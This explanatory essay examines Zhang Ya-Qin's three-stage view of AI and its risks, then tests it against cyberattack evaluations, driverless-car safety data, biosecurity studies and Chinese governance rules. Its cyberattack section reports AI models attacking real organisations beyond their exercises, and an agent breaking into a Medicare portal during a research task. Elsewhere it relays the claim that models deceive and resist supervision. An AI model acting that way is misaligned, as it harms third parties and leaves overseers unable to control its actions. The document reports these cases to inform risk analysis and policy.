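# Zhang Ya-Qin on information, physical and biological intelligence and their risks

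## The three stages and the claim that risk grows

Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤, born in 1966) is a Chinese-American computer scientist and former technology executive who holds a chair in AI science at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He first worked on image and video compression, and international standards use several techniques he invented, according to a speaker biography, NetEase's *重要嘉宾:清华大学张亚勤院士*. He worked at Microsoft for 16 years, heading its Beijing research laboratory for part of that time. He was then president of the Chinese search company Baidu from 2014 until October 2019, and started Apollo, its driverless-car programme. He joined Tsinghua two months after leaving Baidu, as Bo reported in *独家对话张亚勤* (2021), and launched the university's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) on 1 December 2020. He and three other scientists began the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023.

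Zhang divides AI into three kinds. Information intelligence works with language, images, sound and video. Physical intelligence acts in the world through cars, robots, drones, factories and power grids. Biological intelligence is AI connected or applied to living things. He expects the three to reach human level in that order, and since 2023 he has warned that AI becomes more dangerous as it moves beyond information into machines and bodies.

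### From digitisation to three kinds of AI

In 2021 Zhang's theme was digitisation. He told Bo that September that the life sciences were entering "digitalisation 3.0", because gene sequencing, automated experiments and sensors were turning biology into data. One of his institute's teams had already built GeneBert, a model trained on genetic sequences, which improved predictions of where regulatory proteins bind to DNA and helped to screen for a congenital bowel disease. He described AI to Bo as pattern recognition driven by large amounts of data, able to solve many problems but no substitute for the human brain.

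Two years later, after the release of ChatGPT, he was speaking of an "information world" that AI would connect to the physical and biological worlds. The full scheme appears in Zhang (2024), *人工智能发展的一些观点* ("Some views on the development of AI"), dated 6 June 2024. It lists five directions for large models: models that combine many kinds of data, models that act on their own, models small enough for a phone, physical intelligence and biological intelligence. Zhang then picks out information, physical and biological intelligence as the three domains of his forecast. His book 智能涌现 followed in early 2025. Tsinghua AIR's notice of the book, *The Emergence of Intelligence* (2025), presents the integration of the three as the mark of a new cycle of innovation. The publisher's summary, which QbitAI (2025) carried, still uses the older term "digitalisation 3.0", but now for the whole shift from small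 models to large ones and from digital intelligence to physical.

The first two categories are fairly clear. In *Embracing the New Wave of AI*, a speech to young leaders in Beijing in November 2025, Zhang (2025) illustrated information intelligence with his institute's research on language models, including DAPO, a training method it developed with ByteDance. His example of physical intelligence was driverless cars, which he regards as a special kind of robot that needs nearly every part of AI at once.

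Biological intelligence is harder to define because Zhang's examples of it vary. In June 2024 he listed the human body, brain–computer interfaces, drug-making and the life sciences. An undated text that Tsinghua AIR published in 2024 has more everyday examples: within ten years people will play the piano by brainwave, and a prosthetic hand will write, pour coffee and shake hands like a natural one. But in the November 2025 speech his example was the Agent Hospital, a simulation built by the institute's Liu Yang in which the doctors, nurses, pharmacists and patients are all software agents. Zhang said that it does in two days what a large hospital does in two or three years, and that its doctors score 92 percent on a benchmark drawn from the US medical licensing exam, against about 65 percent for the average licensed doctor.

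Nothing in that hospital touches a living body, so by Zhang's own definitions it looks like information intelligence applied to medicine. The label "biological intelligence" therefore covers both machines joined to bodies, which he places up to twenty years away, and programs that compute about biology, which his institute was already building in 2021. The difference matters for any claim about risk because any harm a program can do with knowledge of proteins or pathogens could come before brain implants.

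### Tokens and scale

In the June 2024 text, Zhang argues that one technology can cross all three domains because large models rest on a uniform way of representing data and on consistent gains from increasing their size.

A language model cuts its input into small units called tokens and learns the patterns among them. The tokens don't have to stand for words. Zhang lists video, three-dimensional structures and the point clouds from a car's laser scanner (lidar) as other possible inputs, and the institute's 2024 text adds proteins, cells, genes and brain signals. The same kind of model can train on such data once it is encoded as tokens. Then the scaling law applies, which is the observed tendency of performance to improve as a model's parameters and training data increase. If both claims hold, what worked for language should work for driving and cell biology, given enough data.

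Zhang has been open about the difficulty of getting enough data. On a panel at the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in June 2023, transcribed in Tsinghua AIR's *2023夏季达沃斯* (2023), he said that his institute's robots and Baidu's cars had still collected very little data compared with what was needed. For driving, accident data is scarce because engineers train cars to avoid accidents. His institute fills the gap by cycling between real scenes and simulation, using generative models to create the rare cases. In biology, the institute had built BioMedGPT, a model trained on protein and molecular structures, genes, research papers and patents. It had 1.6 billion parameters, far fewer than the trillion-parameter models he compared it with.

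He does not think scale alone will be enough, either. In June 2024 he predicted that new designs would overturn the dominant model architectures within five years, and he called for algorithms a hundred times more efficient. (In its text of that year, his institute estimated that the brain, which runs on under 20 watts, is perhaps a thousand times more efficient than large models.) By November 2025 he was saying that the gains from ever larger initial training had flattened because the data was nearly used up. He said progress now came from methods applied after that training, namely reinforcement learning, longer reasoning at the moment of use, and agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks of many steps. His argument about tokens is therefore unchanged, but his argument about scaling now rests on these later methods. Together they are still a reasonable basis for expecting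 AI to spread from domain to domain, but not for predicting how fast, because that depends on data that people have yet to gather from roads, homes and laboratories.

The same argument supports his worry about risk, though he does not spell out how. In *中国工程院院士张亚勤在博鳌接受《环球时报》专访*, a March 2025 interview for the Global Times, Zhang told Chen that 80 percent of the "brain" behind future robots will be identical and only the limbs will differ. He welcomed this as the condition for real machine intelligence. But robots that share a brain would also share its faults, so an error that produces a false sentence in a chatbot today could produce a wrong movement in many kinds of machine at once.

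### The forecast and the new Turing test

In Alan Turing's test, a person conversing by text tries to tell a machine from a human. On the June 2023 panel, Zhang called ChatGPT the first software to pass it. His forecast therefore uses a "new Turing test", which AI must pass separately in each domain. In the June 2024 text, he expected AI to pass it in 0 to 5 years for information intelligence, 0 to 10 for physical and 0 to 20 for biological, and to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 15 to 20 years.

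He names no judges, list of tasks or pass mark. He comes closest to a standard with cars, which he says should drive at least ten times more safely than a human and as naturally as an experienced driver. Only the requirement for natural driving resembles Turing's idea of testing likeness to a human. The safety requirement tests superiority, and a car that crashes a tenth as often as people do is easy to tell apart from a person over enough miles. The standard for biological intelligence is even less clear. A capable human can drive and fold laundry, but no human does the job of a brain implant, so it is not obvious what performance the implant would have to match.

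His definition of AGI is more precise. He told Chen that it means surpassing the great majority of people at the great majority of tasks, and that "great majority" means more than 95 percent. This makes the third stage seem unnecessary for AGI, since a system could meet the definition without being wired to a nervous system. Yet Zhang expects AGI to arrive only when biological intelligence matures.

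He has repeated the forecast several times. In calendar years it comes out as follows.

| Source and date | Information | Physical | Biological | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, June 2024 | by 2029 | by 2034 | by 2044 | 2039–2044 |
| Chen, March 2025 | about 2030 | about 2035 | about 2040–2045 | about 2040–2045 |
| Zhang, November 2025 | before late 2030 | driverless cars 2028–2030, humanoid robots about 2035 | about 2040–2045 | given by domain |

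The last date, for biological intelligence, has slipped from 2044 to 2045. If Zhang had kept to 2044, he would have said in November 2025 that it was at most 18 or 19 years off, but he again said 15 to 20. Technology forecasts often recede like this, but a slip of about a year proves little when he forecasts in multiples of five. The change in how he used the word "AGI" is more interesting. In 2024 it meant the end of all three stages, but in November 2025 he spoke of reaching "AGI in digital or informational AI" in under five years, as if each domain had its own AGI.

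Each window in Zhang's 2024 forecast starts at zero, and its end is the latest date by which he expected that kind of AI to reach human level. The forecast therefore allows for work on physical or biological AI to succeed early, or to do harm before it succeeds. "Stage" is a slightly misleading word, because the three run side by side and finish at different times. The Global Times interview instead presents them as three steps to be taken in turn.

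December 2026 is the midpoint of the forecast's first window. In mathematics, AI has already gone well past a capable human. It has solved problems that specialists had left open for decades, and computers have checked many of the proofs. In language, the best models write, translate and program at a professional level, and often finish pieces of software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Zhang's five years now look cautious for those two abilities. He also put images, sound and video in the first window. He stated no test, so nobody can say exactly when AI passes in all of them, but it would be unreasonable to count this part of the forecast as a miss. The early success is weaker evidence for the later dates, because text was already available in bulk.

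The 2024 text from Zhang's institute also raises the more speculative possibility that in fifty or a hundred years AI will give rise to a new form of life, a fusion of silicon-based and carbon-based life that would make people in some sense superhuman. Zhang returned to the idea with Chen, saying that machine intelligence would add to human intelligence until a person's IQ might be 1,200 instead of 120. He does not explain how this would happen. This fusion differs from the merging of information, physical and biological intelligence that he predicted in June 2024, which concerns kinds of AI and could happen without changing anyone's body.

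### What he has said about risk

On the June 2023 panel, Zhang described how his institute puts large models onto phones, robots and other devices. He added, almost as an aside, that connecting the information world to the physical and biological world would bring "a plethora of safety issues and risks".

On 24 March 2024, Zhang told the China Development Forum, an annual conference in Beijing, that the risk from AI models was still manageable but would increase rapidly when information intelligence extended to physical and biological intelligence, the business news service Yicai reported. He argued that development and governance therefore had to proceed together. He described three layers of risk. The first is in software, where AI produces errors and false information. The danger grows in the second, when people connect that software to robots and drones, and to the human brain through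 brain–computer interfaces. The third arises when economic, financial and military systems come to rely on AI.

The undated institute text from the same year lists a different set of three risks. The first is false information, such as faked voices of American presidential candidates. The second arises when information intelligence is extended to physical and biological intelligence, where a model that escapes control or falls into the wrong hands could do great damage. The third is a threat to human survival on the scale of nuclear weapons or pandemics. The text also uses the word "exponential" in connection with the wide use of large models in finance, the military and decision-making, but gives no figures.

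In 2024, Zhang claimed that risk jumps once, when AI moves beyond the screen. He did not say that it rises again from physical to biological AI. On both occasions, he put robots and brain interfaces at the same level of risk. The next level was either dependence on AI in banks and armies or a danger to the species, neither of which is a stage in his scheme.

His other statements fit a single rise in risk beyond the digital domain better than a rise at each stage. In the June 2024 text he asked for more controllable and more explicable models, especially once autonomous, embodied and biological AI are in large-scale use, listing autonomy alongside the other two. In the November 2025 speech he called the risk real, "especially when expanding from digital to physical and biological domains". In the Chinese translation published with the speech, the risks become more complex, which is a milder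 claim. He does not rank biological AI as more dangerous than physical AI in any of these talks, so anyone who tests whether risk rises at each stage is testing a stronger claim than his.

In the Global Times interview, Zhang told Chen that people should start treating AI risk as seriously as nuclear weapons. But when asked for the greatest risk, he named "AI isolation", a split of the world into separate AI systems for geopolitical reasons, and said the technical risks can be overcome. He said isolation would hold back everyone's development. The two views are compatible, since a shared danger would be harder to manage in a divided world, but Zhang did not make that argument.

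Zhang did not always tie risk to the three stages, even in late 2025. *抓住人工智能大机遇* ("Seizing the great opportunity of AI"), an editorial in the journal 科技导报 (Zhang, 2025), discussed physical and biological AI under the heading of breakthroughs and attributed the dangers to other sources. Zhang wrote that the risk of someone using AI maliciously in the chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear field had risen from low to medium, but he did not say whose scale he was using. He also wrote that models had begun to deceive, evade their constraints and resist human supervision. Agents multiplied the risk, in his view, because their behaviour is hard to predict and one failure can set off others. He expected risk to expand sharply wherever powerful AI runs scientific research or critical infrastructure.

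The chemical and biological item fits poorly with the idea of a jump. If a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner useful advice, the harm is biological, but the chatbot is information intelligence, which Zhang had described as manageable eighteen months before. Either the danger arrived a stage early, or the damage depends on what a person or an agent can do with a model's output rather than on the stage.

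In an interview published on 4 June 2026, Zhang gave his most recent list of risks, sorted by cause: technical malfunction, misuse and social disruption (Ge, *'ChatGPT Moment' for Physical AI Is About Five Years Away, Expert Says*, 2026). His earlier concern now falls under the first cause, where his example of a catastrophic malfunction is a group of agents or robots gaining access to power grids, nuclear power stations or financial networks. In the same interview he said that mainstream AI had not yet substantially entered the physical world. By his account, then, most of the jump he has been warning about since 2023 was still to come.

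## Cyberattack, driverless cars and biology as tests of the claim

Zhang says that risk grows as AI moves from information into physical and biological systems, but he has not explained why. The argument below is a reconstruction, not his own wording. The lasting harm to expect in a year from one kind of AI is the product of four factors: the number of systems in use, how often each one fails badly or is misused, how much damage each incident does, and the share of that damage that cannot be undone.

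His remarks give reasons to expect most of these factors to rise. In June 2026 he told Ge that robots may eventually outnumber people, and that the scale of use would surge once AI was inside cars, drones and infrastructure. Failures could become more frequent because, as he has admitted, engineers have little data on rare and dangerous situations. Failures can also do more damage when a machine can hit somebody. He says little about reversibility, which may matter most because a death can't be undone the way a false sentence can be corrected.

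The figures in this example are invented.

| | Office chatbot | Household robot | More reliable robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems in use | 1 million | 2 million | 2 million |
| Serious failures per system per year | 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Damage per failure | $1,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Share that nobody can undo | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Lasting harm per year | $1 million | $200 million | $500,000 |

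The household robot is twice as common as the chatbot, fails twice as often and does ten times the damage, and a five times larger share of that damage is permanent. Together, these differences multiply the lasting harm by 200. If engineers cut the robot's failure rate to 1 in 20,000, as in the last column, the robots do half as much lasting harm as the chatbots, although they are still worse on every other factor. Whether risk grows therefore depends on whether reliability improves faster than the other factors worsen.

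The multiplication also treats failures as separate events. A hundred cars that break down in the same minute can block a city's roads, while the same breakdowns spread over a hundred days would be a nuisance.

### Cyberattack

Cyberattacks are a risk of the kind of AI that Zhang called manageable in 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures this risk with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic, became the first model to complete the institute's range The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimated that it would take humans 20 hours.

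A much harder range, Zero Energy, took five months to design and secure. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. It has stronger controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in, as the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The newer model's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. (Twelve successes in a row are still compatible with a true success rate of about 78 percent, so "all 12" does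 not mean "always".)

The test favoured the attacker. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A company with alert defenders would be a harder target. But the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had expected the range to hold for a lot longer. The price also matters, because if an attempt costs $168 and needs no expert, many more people can afford to make one.

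A series of accidents has shown how AI models treat real networks, which simulated networks can't show. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during security exercises. According to the exercise instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, assuming that the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. An unreleased research model stopped once it realised that its environment was real.

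Anthropic first attributed these incidents mainly to the faulty setup. After closer study, it concluded that the models had also explained away evidence that should have stopped them. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points within the incident, adding clearer signs that the situation was real, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time, and two newer models roughly 30 percent. The researchers found no evidence that the models were concealing anything or pursuing a goal beyond the exercise. They also searched about 481 million transcripts of other runs and found no other case as severe. This is only partly reassuring, because just 9.2 million of those transcripts contained enough signs of internet access to justify a closer look.

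An OpenAI agent did something similar on 19 June 2026, although its task was to research medical spending, not to complete a hacking exercise. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported that the government said the agent had reached no personal information, and that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called what it took "not particularly sensitive". The damage was therefore small, but Australia's security agencies had missed the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of past runs, but did not email the agency responsible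 until 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, so nobody in Australia could have limited the harm if the agent had done something worse.

One objection to Zhang is that, in these cases, software alone already poses a grave risk, even without robots. He could reply that an attack that shuts down a power grid moves from his first stage to his second, because his scheme places power grids under physical intelligence. There is some evidence that models can carry out attacks on physical systems. A newer version of Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 tries after every earlier model had failed, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

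The reply is right about where the worst damage would occur, but it doesn't support the claimed order of events. An AI can attack a power station that has no AI of its own. Engineers connected grids to computers decades ago, so information intelligence can do physical damage as soon as it is good enough at breaking in, whether or not physical intelligence has matured. The reply also uses "physical" too broadly. Zhang counted financial networks as critical physical infrastructure when he spoke to Ge, and if those count as physical, almost any serious cyberattack would confirm his claim.

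### Driverless cars and robots

Zhang is not a neutral forecaster of driverless cars, because he started Apollo while he was president of Baidu. An undated biography names him as chairman of the Apollo alliance, a group of more than 200 partners around an open driving platform. But his forecasts about driverless cars are easier to check than his others because they are more specific.

In June 2024 Zhang predicted a "ChatGPT moment" for 2025, when driverless cars in one large city with complicated traffic would drive as well as an experienced human. He expected 10 percent of new cars to be capable of L4 by 2030, meaning they could drive without a human driver within defined areas and conditions. He calls a car that meets his tenfold safety standard a 好司机, or good driver, and one that also drives naturally a 老司机, or old hand.

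The best evidence on safety comes from Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, found 85 percent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same areas. By that measure, the cars are between six and seven times safer. Waymo's later count, at 127 million miles in September 2025, showed a 91 percent reduction in these crashes, which is about eleven times safer, but only about an 80 percent reduction in crashes with any injury, which is five times safer. Whether the cars meet Zhang's standard depends on which crashes are counted. Waymo's staff produced all these figures, and they cover only the places where the company chose to operate. Tony Han, who founded the Chinese robotaxi company WeRide,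 expects driverless cars to become ten times safer than humans within a decade, according to Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*.

Baidu's figures measure the scale of its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, but not its safety. Citing the company's results, 杨 (2026) reported in *百度Q3财报* that the service had reached 30 cities by October 2026. By the end of that month, its cars had driven more than 390 million kilometres autonomously, 34 million of them in the third quarter. 杨 calls the safety record excellent but gives no crash rate to compare with that of human drivers.

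The cars do worse when judged as "old hands", or experienced drivers. Gioino lists a Waymo that drove past police cars at a crime scene in Atlanta in February 2026, and another that blocked ambulances in Austin a month later while a gunman was active. In Los Angeles, a car could not follow an officer's directions to turn round and leave, which an experienced driver would know how to do. Zhang's forecast for 2025 was close to right on safety, but his prediction that the cars would reach the level of an old hand that year looks premature.

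Zhang's date has moved too. In his late-2025 editorial, he expected driverless cars to have a "DeepSeek moment", named after the Chinese language model, by 2030. His forecast was still for L4 cars, but he now put them at "more than" 10 percent of new cars. People buy very roughly 90 million new vehicles a year worldwide, so a tenth would be about nine million. Waymo's San Francisco fleet was 800 to 1,000 cars in December 2025. The forecast can still come true, but only if carmakers start selling L4 cars to the public in very large numbers within four years.

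Crash rates are a poor measure of the risk that a whole fleet fails at once. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than a hundred Apollo Go cars stopped at the same time in Wuhan, some on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Caixin Global (2026) put the start at 8:57 p.m. and reported minor collisions but no injuries. The police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). A few weeks later, the Chinese government suspended new permits for driverless cars nationwide. A similar failure happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out the traffic lights and Waymo's cars blocked roads and held up emergency vehicles.

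When one driverless car can't determine what to do, stopping is usually right. But a hundred cars stopping together create a hazard, and making each car safer does not necessarily make that less likely. If most robots come to share one "brain", as Zhang predicts and welcomes, they can be expected to have the same weakness.

So far, though, driverless cars seem to have reduced harm per mile. They replace human drivers, and crashes on the world's roads kill more than a million people a year. Driverless cars are the case in the table's last column, where reliability outweighs everything else. Zhang asks for a tenfold improvement in safety and warns of rapidly growing risk, but he doesn't say how the two fit together. They are compatible if ordinary crashes become rarer while the worst possible incident becomes more severe.

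Other robots are further behind, as his date of about 2035 for humanoids implies. In June 2026 he told Ge that household robots face substantial hurdles because homes are so complicated, and he gave no year for the prediction that robots may outnumber people. Without a year, the prediction can't be proved wrong or used to estimate the number of machines, on which much of the reconstructed argument depends.

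### Biology

What Zhang calls biological intelligence overlaps only a little with what most people fear from AI and biology. Brain–computer interfaces are the clearest example. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card and colleagues, 2024) describes a man who had lost intelligible speech to motor neurone disease and had 256 electrodes placed in his brain. A computer turned the signals into words with about 97 percent accuracy. A fault in such a device could do the patient terrible harm that would be very hard to reverse. But trials like this one involve few people, so few such systems are in use, and a fault in one patient's implant would not endanger large numbers of people.

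AI-designed drugs could reach far more people, but regulators make developers test them first. Rentosertib, a lung disease treatment that Insilico Medicine developed with AI, had reached a trial with 71 patients by 2025. This testing delays the benefits, but it also catches many failures before they spread. Zhang told Ge that biological AI will take longer to commercialise than physical AI.

King and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Design of Novel Bacteriophages with Genome Language Models*, used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. The models' developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. Designing genomes with AI is biological intelligence in Zhang's sense, and it already exists. Reversibility is a much more serious matter here, because an organism that copies itself can't be recalled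 like a faulty car.

People can also misuse general chatbots, without any such specialised tool. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of abuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Such attempts are weak evidence of whether the model made a difference. To find out, researchers have to compare beginners who have a model with beginners who have only the internet.

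Two such comparisons appeared in early 2026, with different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners answered difficult questions relevant to biosecurity at a computer, and those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without. The assisted beginners also outscored experts on most of the tests that experts had taken. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested 153 beginners in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. About 5 percent of those with AI completed the core set of tasks, against about 7 percent of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance.

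The most likely explanation is that laboratory work takes practical skill, which people don't gain from a model's description of a technique. The laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, which are far weaker than those of December 2026, so its result may no longer hold. Either way, this danger comes from general chatbots and does not depend on reaching Zhang's third stage.

### The order in which the risks arrive

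The dangers have not appeared in the order in which Zhang expects the technologies to mature. Information intelligence produced the cyberattacks and also provides the advice that could help someone misuse biology, while driverless cars, the most advanced form of physical intelligence, have so far made driving safer per mile. The International Dialogues on AI Safety's April 2026 statement from London likewise puts cyberattack before biology.

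The order seems to depend on how much of a harmful task a model can finish without a person doing physical work. A model can carry out an attack on a computer network from beginning to end because every step is something it can type. A biological attack still needs a person at a bench, and in the one laboratory trial, the model's help did not make beginners significantly better at that work. Physical intelligence could change that. If anyone could hire a robot laboratory to do the bench work, advice that is useless to an unskilled beginner today would become dangerous, even if the advice itself had not improved.

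## His proposals for classification, responsibility and research money

Zhang's text of June 2024 ends with five recommendations for governing AI. He wants regulators to classify models by risk, and a person or company to be responsible for every robot and agent, which he calls entity mapping. He wants at least a tenth of the money spent on large models to go to research on their risks. He also wants red lines for AI, such as never copying itself without human approval, and wants governments to coordinate their rules. His institute's undated text from the same year goes further, proposing a compulsory register of powerful models and a procedure for shutting them down. None of these proposals depends on his three stages being right, since a register can include both chatbots and cars.

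### Grading models and their uses

Zhang sees little need to regulate ordinary large models. But a model like Sora, OpenAI's video generator, needs a proper evaluation and limits on where people may use it, according to the Tsinghua AIR text. In June he added that high-risk settings such as medicine and driving need strict safety standards. The argument for grading uses by risk is that a mistake does more harm in an operating theatre than in a chat window, and inspectors have limited time.

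His list of things to evaluate is less convincing. Besides safety and reliability in general, it names accuracy, response speed, use of resources and privacy. A hospital could use those measures to judge whether a product works, but not whether the model could break into its network. The AI Security Institute uses cyber ranges to test for that kind of ability.

The word "frontier" is also ambiguous, because models keep improving. If it means the few best models at any time, a model that can break into a company network will move into the lightly regulated class as soon as better ones appear. If it means a fixed level of ability, regulators will have more models to test every year. The fixed level costs more but makes better sense, because a model that can break into the network is just as dangerous after better ones appear.

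China has since adopted its own grading scheme. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. It sets five levels of risk based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The last criterion improves on Zhang's version, because a minor fault in a system on a hundred million phones can do more harm than a serious one in a single clinic. On 15 July 2026 the committee released a draft national standard with methods for grading AI applications, China Briefing reported.

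The Cyberspace Administration and two other government bodies issued separate guidelines for agents in May 2026. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* has a translation. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide where agents may work, and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the guidelines rely mostly on self-assessment by companies and on platform rules. They also support compulsory standards in healthcare and transport, the sectors of Zhang's two examples.

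The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal shows the weakness of grading agents by setting. A regulator who graded it by its task, ordinary office research, would probably have put it in the light tier, even though the risk came from its ability to reach and break into other people's computers. The guidelines rightly require an agent to stay within what its user has authorised, but a company's self-assessment is a weak way to enforce this.

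Grading AI systems by the setting they are used in also misses harmful knowledge, because a developer can't know in advance who will ask for it. TC260 warned that terrorists might obtain weapons knowledge through AI, and proposed changing the model itself by leaving sensitive nuclear, biological and chemical data out of training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

### Who answers for a machine

Entity mapping begins with labels. Zhang wants AI-made content to be marked, as advertisements are, so that people can tell a digital person from a real one. He concedes that the labels on advertisements have become harder to see, and platforms may do the same with AI labels. Since 1 September 2025, Chinese rules have required visible labels on AI-made content that could mislead people, and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Honest companies will comply, but a forger who runs an open-weight model at home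 can leave the labels off, and a screenshot does not keep the metadata.

Similarly, China's science ministry issued ethical guidelines on 30 November 2026 under which robots should carry a prominent marker and must not pass for human, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026).

The other half of entity mapping requires every robot to map to a person or company with legal standing, so that anyone can trace responsibility when the robot goes wrong. Zhang calls the robot a "subordinate" and the person or company its "principal". He made the same demand for all agents at the Boao Forum in March 2026, as reported in *This year can be called the first year of AI intelligent entities* (2026).

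Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a cyclist and breaks her wrist. One company made the robot, another developed the model that steers it, a third operates the delivery service and a leasing firm owns the robot. Zhang's rule links the robot to a named company but doesn't settle which of the four it should be. If it is the operator, the cyclist knows where to send her claim. This helps her because she can't find out for herself which company failed.

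If a robot injures a cyclist, the operator may not be at fault. If the brakes were defective, the maker is to blame. If the model misclassified a bicycle as a shadow, the developer is to blame, and perhaps also the maker, who chose the model and should have tested it. The operator is to blame if it sent the robot out on ice against the maker's instructions, and the owner is to blame if it put off a repair to save money. The operator could pay the cyclist first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. If the injury costs 100,000 yuan and a court puts 70 percent of the blame on the developer, the operator pays the cyclist 100,000 and claims back 70,000. This works only if the robot recorded what it detected and which software it was running, and if the developer can still pay.

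Chinese law does not yet have a special rule for this. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains that China has no single AI law and governs AI through general statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Zhang Linghan, Yang Jianjun and other legal scholars have circulated a draft AI law, the *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. Its Article 7, in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*, makes developers, providers and users each liable for their own activities. That principle would help the four companies divide the bill, but on its own it doesn't establish which of them the cyclist should approach first.

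The evidence problem has had more attention for humanoid robots. An industry ministry committee published a standard in mid-2026 that gives each humanoid a permanent 29-character identity code, according to Xinhua's *人形机器人拥有"身份证"* (2026). Sellers must register every humanoid sold or used in China. Only authorised repairers may replace key parts, and they must then relink the code to the robot and retest the robot. The committee's chairman, Xie Shaofeng, explained that without a trustworthy chain of data, it is hard to tell a user's mistake from a product defect. More than 28,000 robots had codes by June. The standard would not help the cyclist, because a delivery robot on wheels is not a humanoid.

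Software agents are harder to identify because they have no body to carry a number. The May 2026 guidelines only propose to "explore" registration platforms that would record an agent's identity and developer. In June, the market regulator published a national standard for connecting agents, which includes identity codes and a single system for managing them (Cao, *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*, 2026). In November, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and others joined a state research academy in a voluntary pact that includes ways to verify agents (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact*, 2026).

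None of these measures can find the owner of an agent who wants to stay hidden. Someone can download an open-weight model, build an agent around it and run it on a server rented with a stolen card. The agent would have no identity code, or would use somebody else's. Banks and shopping sites could refuse to deal with agents that lack a valid identity, which would stop a good deal of fraud, but an agent that breaks into a network doesn't identify itself first. Regulators could instead hold the model's publisher responsible for every copy, but that would discourage anyone from publishing models at all. Entity mapping therefore works much better for accidents among companies that want to stay in business than for crime.

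### Ten percent for research on risk

Zhang asks companies, state funds and research institutes to spend at least 10 percent of their investment in large models on studying the risks. He wants the research to be technical as well as legal and political, and he wants engineers to start now. Of his recommendations, this is the one that addresses failures like that of Claude Mythos 5, which explained away the signs that it was attacking a real company. Better records and clearer liability would not have stopped it from doing so, and nobody yet knows how to prevent that kind of failure reliably.

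He doesn't define "investment", and the sum depends heavily on the definition. Yicai reported the proposal as 10 percent of developers' "funds", which is no clearer. A company might, for example, put $10 billion into AI in a year, $8 billion of it into data centres and $2 billion into research.

| Rule | Spending on risk research |
|---|---|
| 10 percent of research spending | $200 million |
| One third of research spending | about $667 million |
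| 10 percent of all investment | $1 billion |

The middle row shows the demand Zhang signed in October 2023 at the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In the statement in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the signatories call on leading developers to make "a minimum spending commitment of one third of their AI R&D" and on governments to fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion. Five months later Zhang was asking for 10 percent. If he meant 10 percent of research spending, he had cut the demand by 70 percent. If he meant 10 percent of all investment, he may have raised it, because a tenth of the total is more than a third of the research budget when research is less than 30 percent of the total. The first reading seems more likely for a university professor talking about research, but his wording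 fits the second better.

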